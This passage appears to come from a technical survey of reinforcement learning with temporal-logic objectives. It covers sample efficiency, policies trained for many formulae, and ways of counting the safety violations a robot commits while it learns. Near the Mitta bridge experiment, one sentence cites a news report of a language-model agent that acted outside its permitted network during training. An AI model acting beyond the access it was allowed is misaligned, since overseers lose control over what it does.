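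### Learning more from each step

Practitioners reduce the number of trials mainly by making better use of what the agent observes. One method is counterfactual replay, which updates the entries for every automaton state after each move, as Shao and Kwiatkowska's agent did. Suppose the patrolling robot passes a stairwell with h = 0.1 in both directions. Without counterfactual replay, it needs 44 crossings in each of the two automaton states, or 88 in total, to have a 99% chance of seeing a fall in each. With it, 44 crossings are enough.

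The saving in trials grows with the number of automaton states. For the task of visiting ten places in any order, one move can update entries for 1,024 automaton states, although each update takes computing time. The method works only if the building behaves the same way in every automaton state. If a robot is more likely to slip when carrying a parcel, the load has to be part of the environment's state, and crossings without a parcel no longer show how dangerous the route is with one.

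A different problem with long tasks is that the agent rarely reaches the reward. Suppose a task has five stages and random exploration completes each one with probability 0.1 per run. It completes all five with probability 0.00001, so the agent needs 100,000 runs on average to get its first reward. If the agent could learn the stages one at a time and repeat those it had already learned, it would need about 10 runs to complete each new stage, or about 50 in total.

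The automaton can guide exploration in this way because it shows which labels lead to progress. A common method gives each automaton state q a potential Φ(q), which is higher for states closer to success, and adds

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

to the reward when the automaton moves from q to q′. For the delivery task, let Φ be 0.5 for "parcel" and 0 for the other states. With γ = 0.99, the robot then gains 0.495 at the shelf. It gives up 0.5 when it delivers the parcel or falls on the way, and a small amount for each step it spends carrying the parcel. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards cancel out, so the ranking of the policies does not change. Yang and colleagues cite three papers from 2019 and 2020 that used temporal logic objectives to shape rewards automatically.

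A curriculum changes the order of the tasks instead of the reward. The designer might start the robot at the shelf until it can find the bay, then start it at the dock. This shortens the search, but the designer has to be able to put the robot at any stage of the task. If the early lessons also simplify the building by leaving out the stairwell, the robot may learn to prefer the short route and then have to unlearn that preference by falling.

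None of these methods removes the lower bound in the waiting example. Replay can use a slip to update many table entries, but only after the slip has happened. Extra rewards can lead the robot to the landing sooner, but once there it still slips only once in 100,000 steps on average. The methods help most when learning is slow because of long tasks or duplicated table entries, and least when it is slow because dangers are rare.

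### Fewer trials and fewer accidents

Counterfactual replay can reduce accidents along with trials. In the patrol example, it cuts the expected number of falls from 8.8 to 4.4. Guided exploration can reduce trials but increase accidents, because the automaton contains information about what leads to progress but not about which route is dangerous. Suppose an unguided delivery robot chooses between its routes at random and needs 1,000 trips to learn the task. It makes about 500 trips by the short route and falls about 50 times. A robot drawn to the shelf by an early reward might need only 600 trips but take the short route on nine out of ten of them, and so fall about 54 times.

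Optimistic exploration has a similar drawback, because ω-PAC treats an untried route as certain to succeed even if it is dangerous. If the robot chooses the short route first and k is 1,000, it falls about 100 times before the algorithm counts the route as known. If it had happened to choose the long route first, it might have finished without falling.

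## Training one policy for many formulae

The methods so far learn one policy for one formula, so each new formula requires training again. Suppose the building has 20 shelves and 10 bays, and the robot may have to carry a parcel from any shelf to any bay, which makes 200 delivery formulae. The unguided robot in the last example needed about 1,000 trips to learn one of them, and fell 50 times. Learning all 200 separately would take about 200,000 trips and cause about 10,000 falls, even though the stairwell is the same in every task.

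The number of possible tasks grows much faster when tasks have more stages. LetterWorld, a common test environment, is a 7 × 7 grid in which 12 letters serve as propositions. A three-stage task might name one letter to reach and one to avoid at each stage, with all six letters different, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 665,280 possible tasks. Training a separate policy for each task, at 100,000 steps per policy, would take about 67 billion steps. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained a single policy for tasks of this kind in 15 million steps.

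A single policy can serve many formulae if it takes the formula as an input along with the current state. A table of values would need separate entries for every formula, but a neural network can reuse what it learns from one formula for others. For example, the weights that steer a robot down a corridor help with every task that passes through it. A network trained on many formulae may also satisfy a new one without further training, which is called zero-shot generalisation.

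### The common recipe

Most methods train such a policy in roughly the same way:

1. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random task.
2. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the task into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The policy network takes the embedding and the current observation, and gives each action a probability.
4. After each step, the labels determine what remains of the task, and the encoder processes the remainder.
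5. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and −1 for violating it. Either event ends the episode.
6. After each batch of experience, PPO adjusts the policy and usually the encoder as well.

Updating the task in step 4 gives the agent the memory it needs. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *LTL2Action* that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can earn as much reward as one that sees the whole history. Pannacci and colleagues' agent, which learned its own labels, follows the same steps.

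Even a long training run covers only a small fraction of the possible tasks. Vaezipoor and colleagues' generator of LetterWorld avoidance tasks can produce more than 970 million formulae. If an episode lasts ten steps on average, 20 million steps allow 2 million episodes, so the agent sees at most about 0.2% of the formulae. It has to learn how the parts of a formula work, because it will hardly ever see the same formula twice.

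Long tasks also make the reward rare, as in the earlier five-stage task, which random exploration almost never completes. Vaezipoor and colleagues mix short and long formulae so that the agent can learn from the short ones first. In ZoneEnv, where a robot steers between coloured zones on a walled plane, they still had to limit tasks to two stages because longer tasks gave too little reward.

Jackermeier and Abate raise the difficulty of the training tasks gradually. In LetterWorld, they begin with tasks that have one letter to reach and one to avoid. Once the policy succeeds 95% of the time, they allow up to two letters of each kind, then move to two-stage tasks, and finally to three-stage tasks with up to three letters to avoid at once. When they trained on three-stage tasks from the start instead, learning was slower and varied more between runs.

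The reward of −1 discourages violations, but how strongly depends on the discount factor. Jackermeier and Abate use γ = 0.94 in LetterWorld. With that discount factor and h = 0.1, the delivery robot's short route has a value of 0.9 × 0.94² − 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.70, and the long route has a value of 0.94⁵ = 0.73. The robot therefore learns to take the long route. With h = 0.01, the short route's value rises to 0.87, and the robot takes it instead. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off because they prefer policies that finish quickly, even at a slightly lower satisfaction probability. Their method also works with eventual discounting, which ignores delay, but they leave testing that version to future work.

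### LTL2Action: the formula as a tree

LTL2Action gives the policy the whole remaining formula. It first represents the formula as a tree with one node for each operator and proposition. The delivery formula, ¬w U (p ∧ (¬w U b)), has nine nodes. The outer "until" is at the root, with ¬w on its left branch and the "and" operator on its right. The "and" operator joins p to the inner "until", which has ¬w and b below it.

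A graph neural network, a network that works on nodes and the connections between them, turns the tree into an embedding. Each node v has a list of 32 numbers, x_v, which at first identifies only its own symbol. The network then repeats the update

x_v ← tanh( Σ_r (1/|N_r(v)|) Σ_u W_r x_u ),

where r runs over the types of connection, N_r(v) is the set of nodes connected to v by type r, u runs over that set, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights. There are separate types for the left and right branches of an operator, because ¬w U b and b U ¬w mean different things. Another type connects each node to itself, so that a node keeps its own information.

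Information moves one level up the tree at each update, so the lower w in the delivery formula, which is four levels below the root, affects the root after four updates. The network makes eight updates and then passes the numbers at the root to the policy. Each further stage of a reach-avoid task adds two levels. In a five-stage task the last w would be ten levels down, too far to affect the root at first. Vaezipoor and colleagues did not find this to be a problem, partly because progression removes the upper levels as the agent completes the early stages.

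At the shelf, progression leaves only ¬w U b, and the tree shrinks from nine nodes to four. LTL2Action doesn't treat "avoid" separately, so the network has to learn from the rewards that the agent should avoid a proposition below "not" on the left of an "until".

Vaezipoor and colleagues generate the training formulae with two grammars. Partially ordered tasks combine one to four sequences that the agent can pursue in parallel, each with one to five stages. No action can violate them. Avoidance tasks combine one or two sequences of up to three stages, and each stage also names a proposition to avoid. The delivery formula resembles an avoidance task with one sequence and two stages, except that it uses w twice. The generator never repeats a proposition within a formula, to prevent impossible tasks such as ¬a U a. An agent trained with this generator would never have practised avoiding the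 same thing at both stages, so even the robot's ordinary delivery would require generalisation.

The agent can do part of this learning outside the task environment, in a pretraining exercise called LTLBootcamp. The exercise has only one state, and each action makes one proposition true. The agent has to make the formula true in as few steps as possible. For the delivery formula, the right answer is p followed by b, while choosing w fails at once. The designer then uses the trained formula encoder as the starting point for the real task. Pretraining made learning faster in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. It also lets the agent make mistakes about logic away from a stairwell, though the agent still has to learn where the stairwell is and how to get past it.

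### LTL-Transfer: a library of skills

In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues train separate skills instead of one policy that takes the task as input. They first use an existing algorithm to learn a set of training tasks, 50 in the main experiments. For each stage of each task, the algorithm trains a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Tasks that have a stage in common share the network for that stage.

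Liu and colleagues then describe each skill by the automaton transition it carries out. Each skill has one condition that must hold while it runs and another that ends it. They run the skill repeatedly from every starting position to estimate how often it reaches the intended end. For a new formula, the method builds the automaton and removes every transition that no skill can carry out. It then looks for a path to an accepting state and runs the matching skill with the highest estimated success, or stops if no skill fits.

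The delivery robot might have learned to reach the shelf from the formula F p. That skill's running condition is only ¬p, which permits entering the stairwell, so LTL-Transfer will not use it for the delivery formula. This is true even if the learned route is the long, safe one, because LTL-Transfer compares running conditions rather than routes. It can use a skill learned from ¬w U p, whose running condition excludes the stairwell.

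There are two rules for deciding whether a skill fits a new task. Under the constrained rule, every label that meets the skill's conditions must also meet the task's conditions. Under the relaxed rule, the conditions only have to overlap, but no label the skill permits may lead to permanent failure. The relaxed rule allows many more new tasks. In the main comparison, LTL-Transfer violated no formula, though it sometimes declined a task.

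This protection covers what a skill permits, but not accidents. Liu and colleagues train with γ = 0.9. At that value, a delivery robot with h = 0.1 learns ¬w U p by the short route, because the long route's three extra steps multiply its value by 0.9³ = 0.73, which is less than the short route's 0.9 chance of success. The robot therefore falls down the stairs one time in ten, even though the skill fits the delivery formula perfectly.

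Liu and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in an indoor space divided into 31 cells. After learning 20 tasks, the system transferred its skills to 100 new ones, 50 of which the team ran on the robot. One was to fetch a book and then a bottle of juice, delivering each to a desk. Spot learned only the navigation, while existing software handled grasping and detailed movements.

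### GCRL-LTL: a search through the automaton

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues introduced GCRL-LTL, whose policy takes only a single proposition as its task input. During training, the agent learns to reach each proposition from wherever it is. According to Jackermeier and Abate, at test time the method searches the formula's Büchi automaton for a good sequence of propositions and gives them to the policy one at a time. Because a Büchi automaton can represent tasks that never end, the method also handles the patrol, where it alternates between "go to the shelf" and "go to the bay".

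GCRL-LTL takes the propositions to avoid into account only when it carries out a plan, not when it searches for one. If a parcel is available on two shelves and the nearer one is behind the stairwell, the search can choose the nearer shelf, and the robot then has to try to get past the stairwell. Jackermeier and Abate built a layout of this kind in ZoneEnv, where the formula allowed either of two zones but the forbidden zone made one of them dangerous. GCRL-LTL kept heading for the dangerous one and succeeded in only about 9% of runs.

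### RAD-embeddings: the automaton as a whole

RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya et al., 2024) follow the same idea as LTL2Action but encode a deterministic finite automaton instead of a formula. A graph neural network takes all of the automaton's states and transitions as input. Yalcinkaya and colleagues pretrain the network on combinations of automata derived from reach-avoid tasks, then usually leave it unchanged while PPO trains the policy. The automaton represents propositions to avoid as transitions to a state from which the task can't succeed.

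A finite automaton can express some tasks that LTL cannot, such as reaching the bay after an even number of visits to the shelf, but it cannot express the patrol or any other task that never ends. The encoder also doesn't choose a path through the automaton, so the policy network has to determine both which path to take and how to move in the environment.

### DeepLTL: sequences of things to reach and avoid

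DeepLTL separates these two problems. It takes a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, lists every path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state, and turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. Each stage of the sequence has a set A⁺ of labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path and a set A⁻ of labels that move it anywhere else. Labels that leave the automaton in its current state belong to neither set.

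The delivery automaton has one such path, from "no parcel" through "parcel" to "delivered". With the four labels that occur in the building, it gives two stages:

| Stage | Reach (A⁺) | Avoid (A⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {p}, the shelf | {w}, the stairwell |
| 2 | {b}, the bay | {w}, the stairwell |

When the robot reaches the shelf, only the second stage remains. After "delivered", every label keeps the automaton in its accepting state, so there is nothing left to do. For the patrol, the two stages repeat forever, and DeepLTL cuts the sequence off after a chosen number of visits to an accepting state.

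The encoder turns each set of labels into a list of numbers by adding up learned embeddings of its members and passing the sum through a small network, so the order of the labels does not matter. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, then combines the stages. It reads them backwards so that the agent's current stage comes last and has the most direct effect on the summary. Jackermeier and Abate also tried a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It had more than five times as many parameters as the recurrent network and did worse on all six of their zone tasks.

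During training, the agent practises random reach-avoid sequences without seeing a formula or an automaton. It earns 1 for completing the last stage or −1 for meeting a label in the current avoid set A⁻. At test time, it chooses among the possible sequences using the value function it learned with PPO, which estimates the expected reward from a given state. If the robot has to visit shelves p and q in either order, the automaton allows the sequences "p, then q" and "q, then p", and the agent follows the one with the higher estimated value. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

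This example also shows a difficulty with A⁻. In the sequence "p, then q", reaching q before p moves the automaton off the chosen path, so q counts as something to avoid, even though the visit would be useful. Jackermeier and Abate therefore keep a label in A⁻ at test time only if it would lower the estimated value by at least a set threshold, 0.4 in their experiments. A lower threshold makes the agent follow its chosen path more closely.

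DeepLTL also handles the jumps in a limit-deterministic automaton. When the chosen sequence includes a jump, DeepLTL adds it to the agent's actions, but allows it only if the current label does not immediately break the next stage. In the earlier parking example, this means a robot still at the dock cannot commit to the bay.

Listing every path takes a lot of computation when the stages can be completed in any order. Ten places can be visited in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, even if the robot can be at only one place at a time, while the automaton for this task has only 1,024 states. DeepLTL must also build the automaton, which in the worst case takes a lot of computation too.

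### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal under a safety constraint

GenZ-LTL, introduced by Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) in *One Subgoal at a Time*, shortens the task input further. It finds paths through a Büchi automaton much as DeepLTL does, but gives the policy only the current reach-avoid subgoal. For the delivery formula, the subgoal is "reach p, avoid w" at the dock and "reach b, avoid w" after the shelf, so the policy has no information about the bay while it is at the dock.

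In GenZ-LTL, each subgoal has exactly one label to reach. If the robot could deliver to bay b or bay c, DeepLTL would put both in A⁺ and let the policy choose, while GenZ-LTL would treat them as two subgoals and use learned value functions to choose. GenZ-LTL also defines "avoid" more narrowly, as a label that takes the automaton off every accepting path, so in the task with two shelves in either order, neither shelf counts as one to avoid.

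GenZ-LTL treats each label to avoid as a hard constraint, because encountering one makes the formula impossible to satisfy. It learns two value functions. V_r estimates the reward for reaching the subgoal, and V_h measures the worst violation on the way, with V_h ≤ 0 meaning the agent stays safe. The policy should maximise V_r while keeping V_h ≤ 0 where that is possible, and minimise V_h where a violation is already unavoidable.

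In practice, Guo and colleagues adapt PPO to maximise reward minus λ(s) times the violation, where the multiplier λ(s) can differ from state to state. This multiplier replaces the fixed penalty of −1, which suits only some values of h. Training raises λ(s) where violations persist, so it can reach the necessary size without the designer knowing h, but the robot has to keep falling for it to rise.

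The second main idea reduces what the policy observes. A direct encoding of a subgoal as a string of zeros and ones takes n + 2ⁿ digits for n propositions, because any combination of propositions may be something to avoid. That is 11 digits for the delivery robot and 4,108 for the twelve letters of LetterWorld. But for a robot on its way to the shelf, only the places to reach and the places to avoid matter.

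Suppose the robot has sensors that measure the distance to the nearest shelf, bay and stairwell in each of 16 directions. GenZ-LTL gives the policy only two sets of readings, one for the place to reach and one for the places to avoid. On the way to the shelf, these are the shelf and stairwell readings. On the way to the bay, the bay readings replace the shelf readings, so the policy faces the same kind of problem. If there are several things to avoid, the method keeps only the shortest distance in each direction. This requires equivalent sensors for all propositions, so it would not work if the robot could detect the shelf by distance but the bay only by reading a sign.

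GenZ-LTL needs no curriculum because every training task has a single stage. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives another at random, until the episode runs out of time or the agent violates the constraint. At test time, it chooses the subgoal with the highest V_r − λV_h. It switches to another if it doesn't reach that subgoal within a time limit, set somewhat above the longest time a successful attempt took at the end of training. Guo and colleagues tested this with a formula that the agent could satisfy by reaching either a magenta zone or an overlap between blue and green zones. The test layouts had no such overlap. The other methods usually got stuck looking for one, while GenZ-LTL switched to the magenta zone.

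### SemLTL and StructLTL

Two further methods change how the network receives the task. The first, SemLTL, uses semantically labelled automata, in which each state carries logical information about what it stands for. In the delivery automaton, the state "parcel" would carry the formula ¬w U b, the obligation that remains after the shelf. The network can then use the meaning of a state, as LTL2Action does, and the automaton provides a memory that also works for tasks that never end.

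StructLTL uses sequences of Boolean formulae, which combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". A stage could be "reach p ∧ ¬w" instead of a list of all the labels that meet this condition. The difference in length grows with the number of propositions. If any combination of 12 propositions can be true together, 2,048 labels contain a given proposition, but a formula needs only the proposition. Formulae also show the network that "b or c" and "b or d" have b in common.

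The table compares the six methods described in more detail above.

| Method | Task input | Network | Training tasks | Handling of "avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole remaining formula | Graph network on the syntax tree | Random formulae from two grammars | Reward of −1, learned from the formula |
| LTL-Transfer | None, a separate skill for each transition | One deep Q-network per stage | 50 formulae on one map | Rejects skills whose conditions permit a violation |
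| GCRL-LTL | One proposition to reach | Fully connected policy network | Single propositions | Only while carrying out the plan |
| RAD-embeddings | The whole finite automaton | Pretrained graph network | Combinations of reach-avoid automata | Transitions to a failed state |
| DeepLTL | A reach-avoid sequence | Set encoder and recurrent network | Random sequences of growing length | Reward of −1, and choice of sequence by value |
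| GenZ-LTL | The current reach-avoid subgoal | Policy with separate values for reward and violation | Random single subgoals | Hard constraint with a learned multiplier |

### How much of the task the policy should see

A policy that sees only the current subgoal can reach it in a way that makes a later one harder to reach. Suppose the delivery robot can fetch its parcel from a near shelf, one step away, or a far shelf, four steps away, and can reach both safely. The only route from the near shelf to the bay passes the stairwell, where the robot falls with probability 0.1, while the route from the far shelf is safe. GenZ-LTL compares only the trips to the shelves, so it picks the near shelf and satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. A policy that has learned the two-stage sequence can account for the second trip and choose the far shelf, from which it always succeeds.

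Vaezipoor and colleagues built an extreme case with two rooms. Both contain a blue square, but only one has a green square and only the other has a red one. Each room's door locks behind the agent. Half the tasks require reaching blue and then green, and the other half blue and then red. An agent given only the goal of reaching blue has no basis for choosing a room, and it succeeded in half the tasks. LTL2Action learned to succeed in all of them.

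A short input is less likely to be unfamiliar. A formula with ten stages is new to a network trained on sequences of two or three, but each of its ten subgoals may be of a kind the agent has practised thousands of times. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore expected methods that look only at the next step to generalise better, but did not observe this in their experiments. Guo and colleagues did observe it four years later, when GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate on long sequences while DeepLTL's fell.

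These results are consistent because the agents that saw only the next step were different. The agent in the 2021 experiments learned from ordinary rewards, whereas GenZ-LTL has an explicit constraint and simplified observations. Performance dropped when Guo and colleagues removed the simplified observations, so showing the agent only the next step does not account for the whole improvement.

The test environments also limit the harm from short-sightedness. In LetterWorld, an agent that leaves one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side, and ZoneEnv is an open plane, so the agent can usually get from any place to any other. A poor first choice mostly just delays it. On four of the simpler zone formulae, GenZ-LTL took about 255 steps on average and DeepLTL 220. On four more complex ones, GenZ-LTL was faster, at 409 steps against 505. A poor first choice would do much more harm if the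 robot had a limited battery, or worked in a building with locking doors or stairs it could descend but not climb.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted and can report failure on a formula that the agent could have satisfied. They suggest trying the possible subgoal sequences one after another, if the agent can return to the start each time. A real robot that has locked itself in a room cannot return to the start without help. A designer who knows about the problem can also change the formula to name the far shelf, so that GenZ-LTL does not have to choose a shelf.

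A policy that sees the whole task can still plan badly. DeepLTL chooses between sequences by their estimated values, and those estimates may be poor for sequences longer than any in training. A complicated formula can also be easier to satisfy than a short one. In 98% of runs, DeepLTL satisfied a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but it managed only 82% on a short formula that required it to avoid five letters at once. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that the main difficulty comes from the number of combinations of propositions the agent may meet, and much less from the structure of the formula.

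### New formulae, new propositions and new buildings

"Zero-shot" tasks can differ greatly in how much is unfamiliar, but in most of this work only the formula is new. For example, the robot might have practised "shelf, then bay" and "charger, then shelf" before being given "charger, then shelf, then bay". It already knows all three places and only has to combine them differently.

A new proposition is harder to handle. Suppose the owner adds a second bay and calls it c. LTL2Action gives each proposition its own position in the input, and DeepLTL learns an embedding for each label. Neither has a trained input for c, so the robot cannot carry out even a formula as simple as F c. Adding propositions and training again can also lower performance. A policy that fails to learn one proposition fails every task that needs it, and when Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL in versions of one environment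 with 8 to 20 propositions, performance generally declined as the number grew.

PlatoLTL addresses this problem by treating propositions as instances of parameterised predicates, which are statements with values to fill in. The first bay could be at(12, 3) and the second at(14, 3), where the numbers are coordinates. A network that has practised going to many coordinates can then try a pair it has not seen. This works only if the parameters describe what matters for the task. If the second bay has a ramp in front of it, the robot can't work out how to approach it from the coordinates alone.

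GenZ-LTL's simplified observations may give a similar benefit, since the policy receives distances to "the place to reach" without its name. With a suitable sensor for the second bay, the robot could treat it like the first. All of these methods also require someone to extend the labelling function so that the agent can tell when it has arrived.

Training prepares an agent better for some new environments than for others. LetterWorld and ZoneEnv place the letters or zones at random in every episode, and the agent can observe where they are. Its policy therefore has to work in layouts it has not seen, but the rules of movement stay the same. LTL-Transfer's skills are specific to one map, because the skills and their estimated success rates depend on the position of every object. If somebody moves a shelf, the robot has to learn to reach it again.

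The danger can change without changing anything the policy observes. Suppose the delivery robot trains in buildings where passing a stairwell leads to a fall with probability h = 0.01, using rewards of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.94. It learns to take the short route, as calculated earlier. In a new building with the same layout but a more slippery floor, h may be 0.1. The formula, labels and distance readings are unchanged, so the robot still takes the short route and now falls on one trip in ten.

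## Counting the harm done while the agent explores

A robot's fall counts as a training violation if the robot is still learning, and as an evaluation violation if it happens later because the finished policy suits a less slippery floor. The two need separate counts because a method can cause hundreds of falls during training and still produce a safe policy. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that much of the work on temporal logic objectives, including Hasanbeig's own earlier papers, defines safety by the learned policy's behaviour and offers no protection during learning.

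### Why trial and error leads to falls

Q-learning's convergence proof assumes that the robot keeps trying every action, including the short route. Many methods also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Mitta and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable in a virtual environment, where the agent can always restart. But a safety-critical machine may break before it finishes exploring, as Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) point out in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*.

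The agent also has no data about a danger until it encounters one. Its table is the same whether the robot passed right beside the edge on every crossing or stayed a metre away, because the label w was false in both cases.

A reward that comes only at the end makes this worse. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' scheme, every step that does not reach an accepting state earns 0. Suppose the delivery robot's table starts at 0 everywhere and the robot falls on its first trip. With μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the correction to the entry for the short route is

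0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0) = 0.

The table does not change, so the robot learns nothing from the fall. A fall lowers the entry only once the entry is above 0, which requires a completed delivery followed by another safe crossing.

With a penalty of 1, the first fall would lower the entry to −0.1, but the penalty would not prevent that first fall down the stairs. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) point out in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* that severe penalties can lead to a policy that respects the constraint after enough training, but guarantee nothing in the early stages. In an experiment by Mitta and colleagues, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a 20 × 20 grid where 4% of moves slip in a random direction. Over 1,500 episodes, Q-learning with a penalty entered unsafe states 990.5 times on average and crossed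 the bridge 414.6 times. It made almost no crossings in the first 500 episodes, because each fall ended the episode and the agent usually fell before reaching the bridge. Outside robotics and temporal logic, Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report, describes a language-model agent that acted outside its permitted network during a training run in September 2026, although the reward signal already penalised such behaviour.

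### How often the delivery robot falls

To see at least one fall with probability 95%, the robot needs a number of crossings

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h),

which is 29 crossings for h = 0.1 and 299 for h = 0.01. The expected number of falls is about 3 in both cases. A rarer danger takes longer to find, but finding it with the same confidence costs about as many accidents.

If the long route never fails, a single fall is enough to show that it is the better way to satisfy the formula. The robot needs an actual estimate of h when both routes carry some risk, or when the designer allows some risk in return for speed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of crossings that is enough for any h. The probability that the observed share of falls differs from h by ε or more is at most

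2 exp(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, this requires 738 crossings. With h = 0.1, the robot falls about 74 times to obtain an estimate that is still crude. The earlier requirement to avoid the stairwell with probability at least 0.95 lets the robot take the short route on a share 0.05/h of its trips. The correct share is therefore half, but an estimate of 0.15 would allow the short route on only a third of trips, and an estimate of 0.05 would allow it on all trips.

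Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it must hold even for the worst possible h. The normal approximation, which uses the actual variance h(1 − h), gives about 138 crossings and 14 falls for the same accuracy. For h = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, it gives about 1,500 crossings and 15 falls. So estimating h to within half its value takes about 15 falls, however small h is.

The falls continue after the robot has found the better route. Suppose it already prefers the long route but still chooses between the two at random in 10% of episodes to keep exploring. Over 10,000 episodes it takes the short route about 500 times and falls about 50 times. If the designer instead reduces the probability of a random choice to 1/n in episode n, the robot still tries both routes infinitely often, as the convergence proof requires, but in 10,000 episodes it takes the short route only about 5 times and falls about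 0.5 times. However, 5 crossings would hardly be enough for it to learn which route is better, so reducing exploration prevents accidents only after the robot has already fallen often enough to learn this.

Published experiments with LTL formulae show the same pattern on a larger scale. Hasanbeig and colleagues trained an agent on a slippery grid with the formula F target ∧ G ¬unsafe. Without protection, the agent ended in an unsafe state in 36.48% of 500 training episodes, or about 182 times. In a version of Pacman where the agent had to collect two pieces of food without meeting a ghost, a ghost caught it in 52.69% of 20,000 training episodes, or more than 10,500 times.

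### Ways to keep the count

Researchers can measure the harm of training in several ways:

- total training violations, the number of breaches from the first episode to the last
- the violation rate, which is that total divided by the number of episodes
- the worst single harm, the damage done by the most serious breach
- regret, measured here in lost satisfaction probability
- compliance from the first episode, which requires every episode to satisfy the formula with at least a stated probability

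Aksaray and colleagues state the last of these exactly. The run in every episode j ≥ 0 must satisfy the constraint with at least the required probability, Pr_des, "even in the first episode". Their example is a drone that must keep up with periodic deliveries while it learns which zones are worth monitoring. Under this requirement, if training stops too soon, the drone may have a poor monitoring policy, but it will not have missed deliveries beyond the permitted rate. The guarantee requires the agent to know in advance which transitions are possible and which are sufficiently likely, though not their exact probabilities.

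The measures can rank learners differently by safety. The table compares three delivery robots with h = 0.1. The first takes the short route in each of 200 episodes, then stops training and uses the long route. The second already prefers the long route and explores in 10% of episodes. The third never leaves the dock.

| Learner | Episodes | Falls | Falls per episode | Regret | Success probability per episode |
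|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route 200 times, then stops | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Explores in 10% of episodes | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.995 |
| Stays at the dock | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The robot that stops exploring early does less harm than the one that keeps exploring if we count total falls, but 20 times as much if we count falls per episode. It also misses a limit of 0.95 per episode, which the exploring robot meets. The robot at the dock never falls, but it has by far the largest regret.

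Mitta and colleagues' results include a real example of this. They gave their bridge-crossing agents different starting beliefs about how reliably actions work, and let them refuse actions that seemed to carry more than a 1% risk. With nine possible moves and 500 episodes, agents with a vague belief failed 14.5 times and crossed 17.6 times on average, while agents with an accurate belief failed 15.4 times and crossed 391.7 times. The agents with the vague belief had slightly fewer failures in total but far more per crossing (0.82 against 0.04). In most episodes, they neither crossed nor failed.

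Limiting the probability of failure in each episode does not limit the total number of failures. A robot that satisfies its formula with probability 0.95 in each of 10,000 episodes can still fail about 500 times. Counting falls also gives a dented casing the same weight as an injury. If one fall in 1,000 injures somebody on the stairs, the exploring robot's 50 falls carry about a 5% chance of at least one injury. Whoever pays for repairs may accept its rate of 0.005 falls per episode, but somebody who uses the stairs would care more about the worst single harm and its probability.

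### Time, wear, resets and supervision

Some of the harm is only expense, which a budget can cover. A robot is dangerous if it risks harm that money cannot undo, so it can be expensive to train without being dangerous.

Learning a simple skill by trial and error on a real robot can be inexpensive. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot from parts that cost about $2,200. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of real movement with each of two quite different algorithms. The robot runs on mains power, so nobody has to change a battery. It needs no reset, because its task is to walk back and forth across a circle, and the rewarded direction flips each time it leaves the circle. The team can print replacements for broken body parts. Exploration is still hard on the machine. A $500 version with plastic gears is possible, but Lupu and colleagues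 warn that its motors are more prone to wear and overheating.

Practice is harder to keep going when the task involves objects. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded the time, joint travel (a stand-in for wear) and human help that each attempt by a small robot arm required. One policy moved a cube from the table to a tray and another moved it back, so each reset the task for the other. In an early session of 11 attempts, the 5 failures took 242 seconds in total and the 6 successes took 192. The average failure took about 50% longer than the average success because the arm kept trying until it ran out of time. In later sessions, totalling 51 minutes of robot time, failures took up 27% of the time under one rule for choosing the next attempt and 36% under another, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both policies came from human demonstrations and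 did not change during the sessions, so these figures describe practice by a fairly competent robot. A robot learning from scratch would presumably fail more often.

Training for many formulae takes far more steps than any of the above. Jackermeier and Abate trained their LetterWorld policy for 15 million steps. Each step is a move to the next cell, which might take a wheeled robot a second, so the training would take about 4,167 hours, or 174 days without a pause. Even at the arm's rate of 800 control steps in 48 seconds, it would take 250 hours. If an episode lasts ten steps, the robot would also have to be reset 1.5 million times. At 5 seconds each, about the time Telrandhe and Sharma's arm needs to return to its starting pose, the resets would add 2,083 hours. If one episode in 100 ended in a violation, there would be 15,000 violations.

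Training on real robots uses far fewer steps. *Q-OIL* (2026) allows up to 10,000 steps per task, 1,500 times fewer than the LetterWorld policy took. Even so, a supervisor watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail or gets stuck, and rearranges the objects by hand before every episode. Supervisors do the most work early in training. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has the operator complete the whole task in each of the first 3 to 5 episodes, then let the robot explore, and give another full demonstration after five failures in a row. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), humans controlled roughly 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

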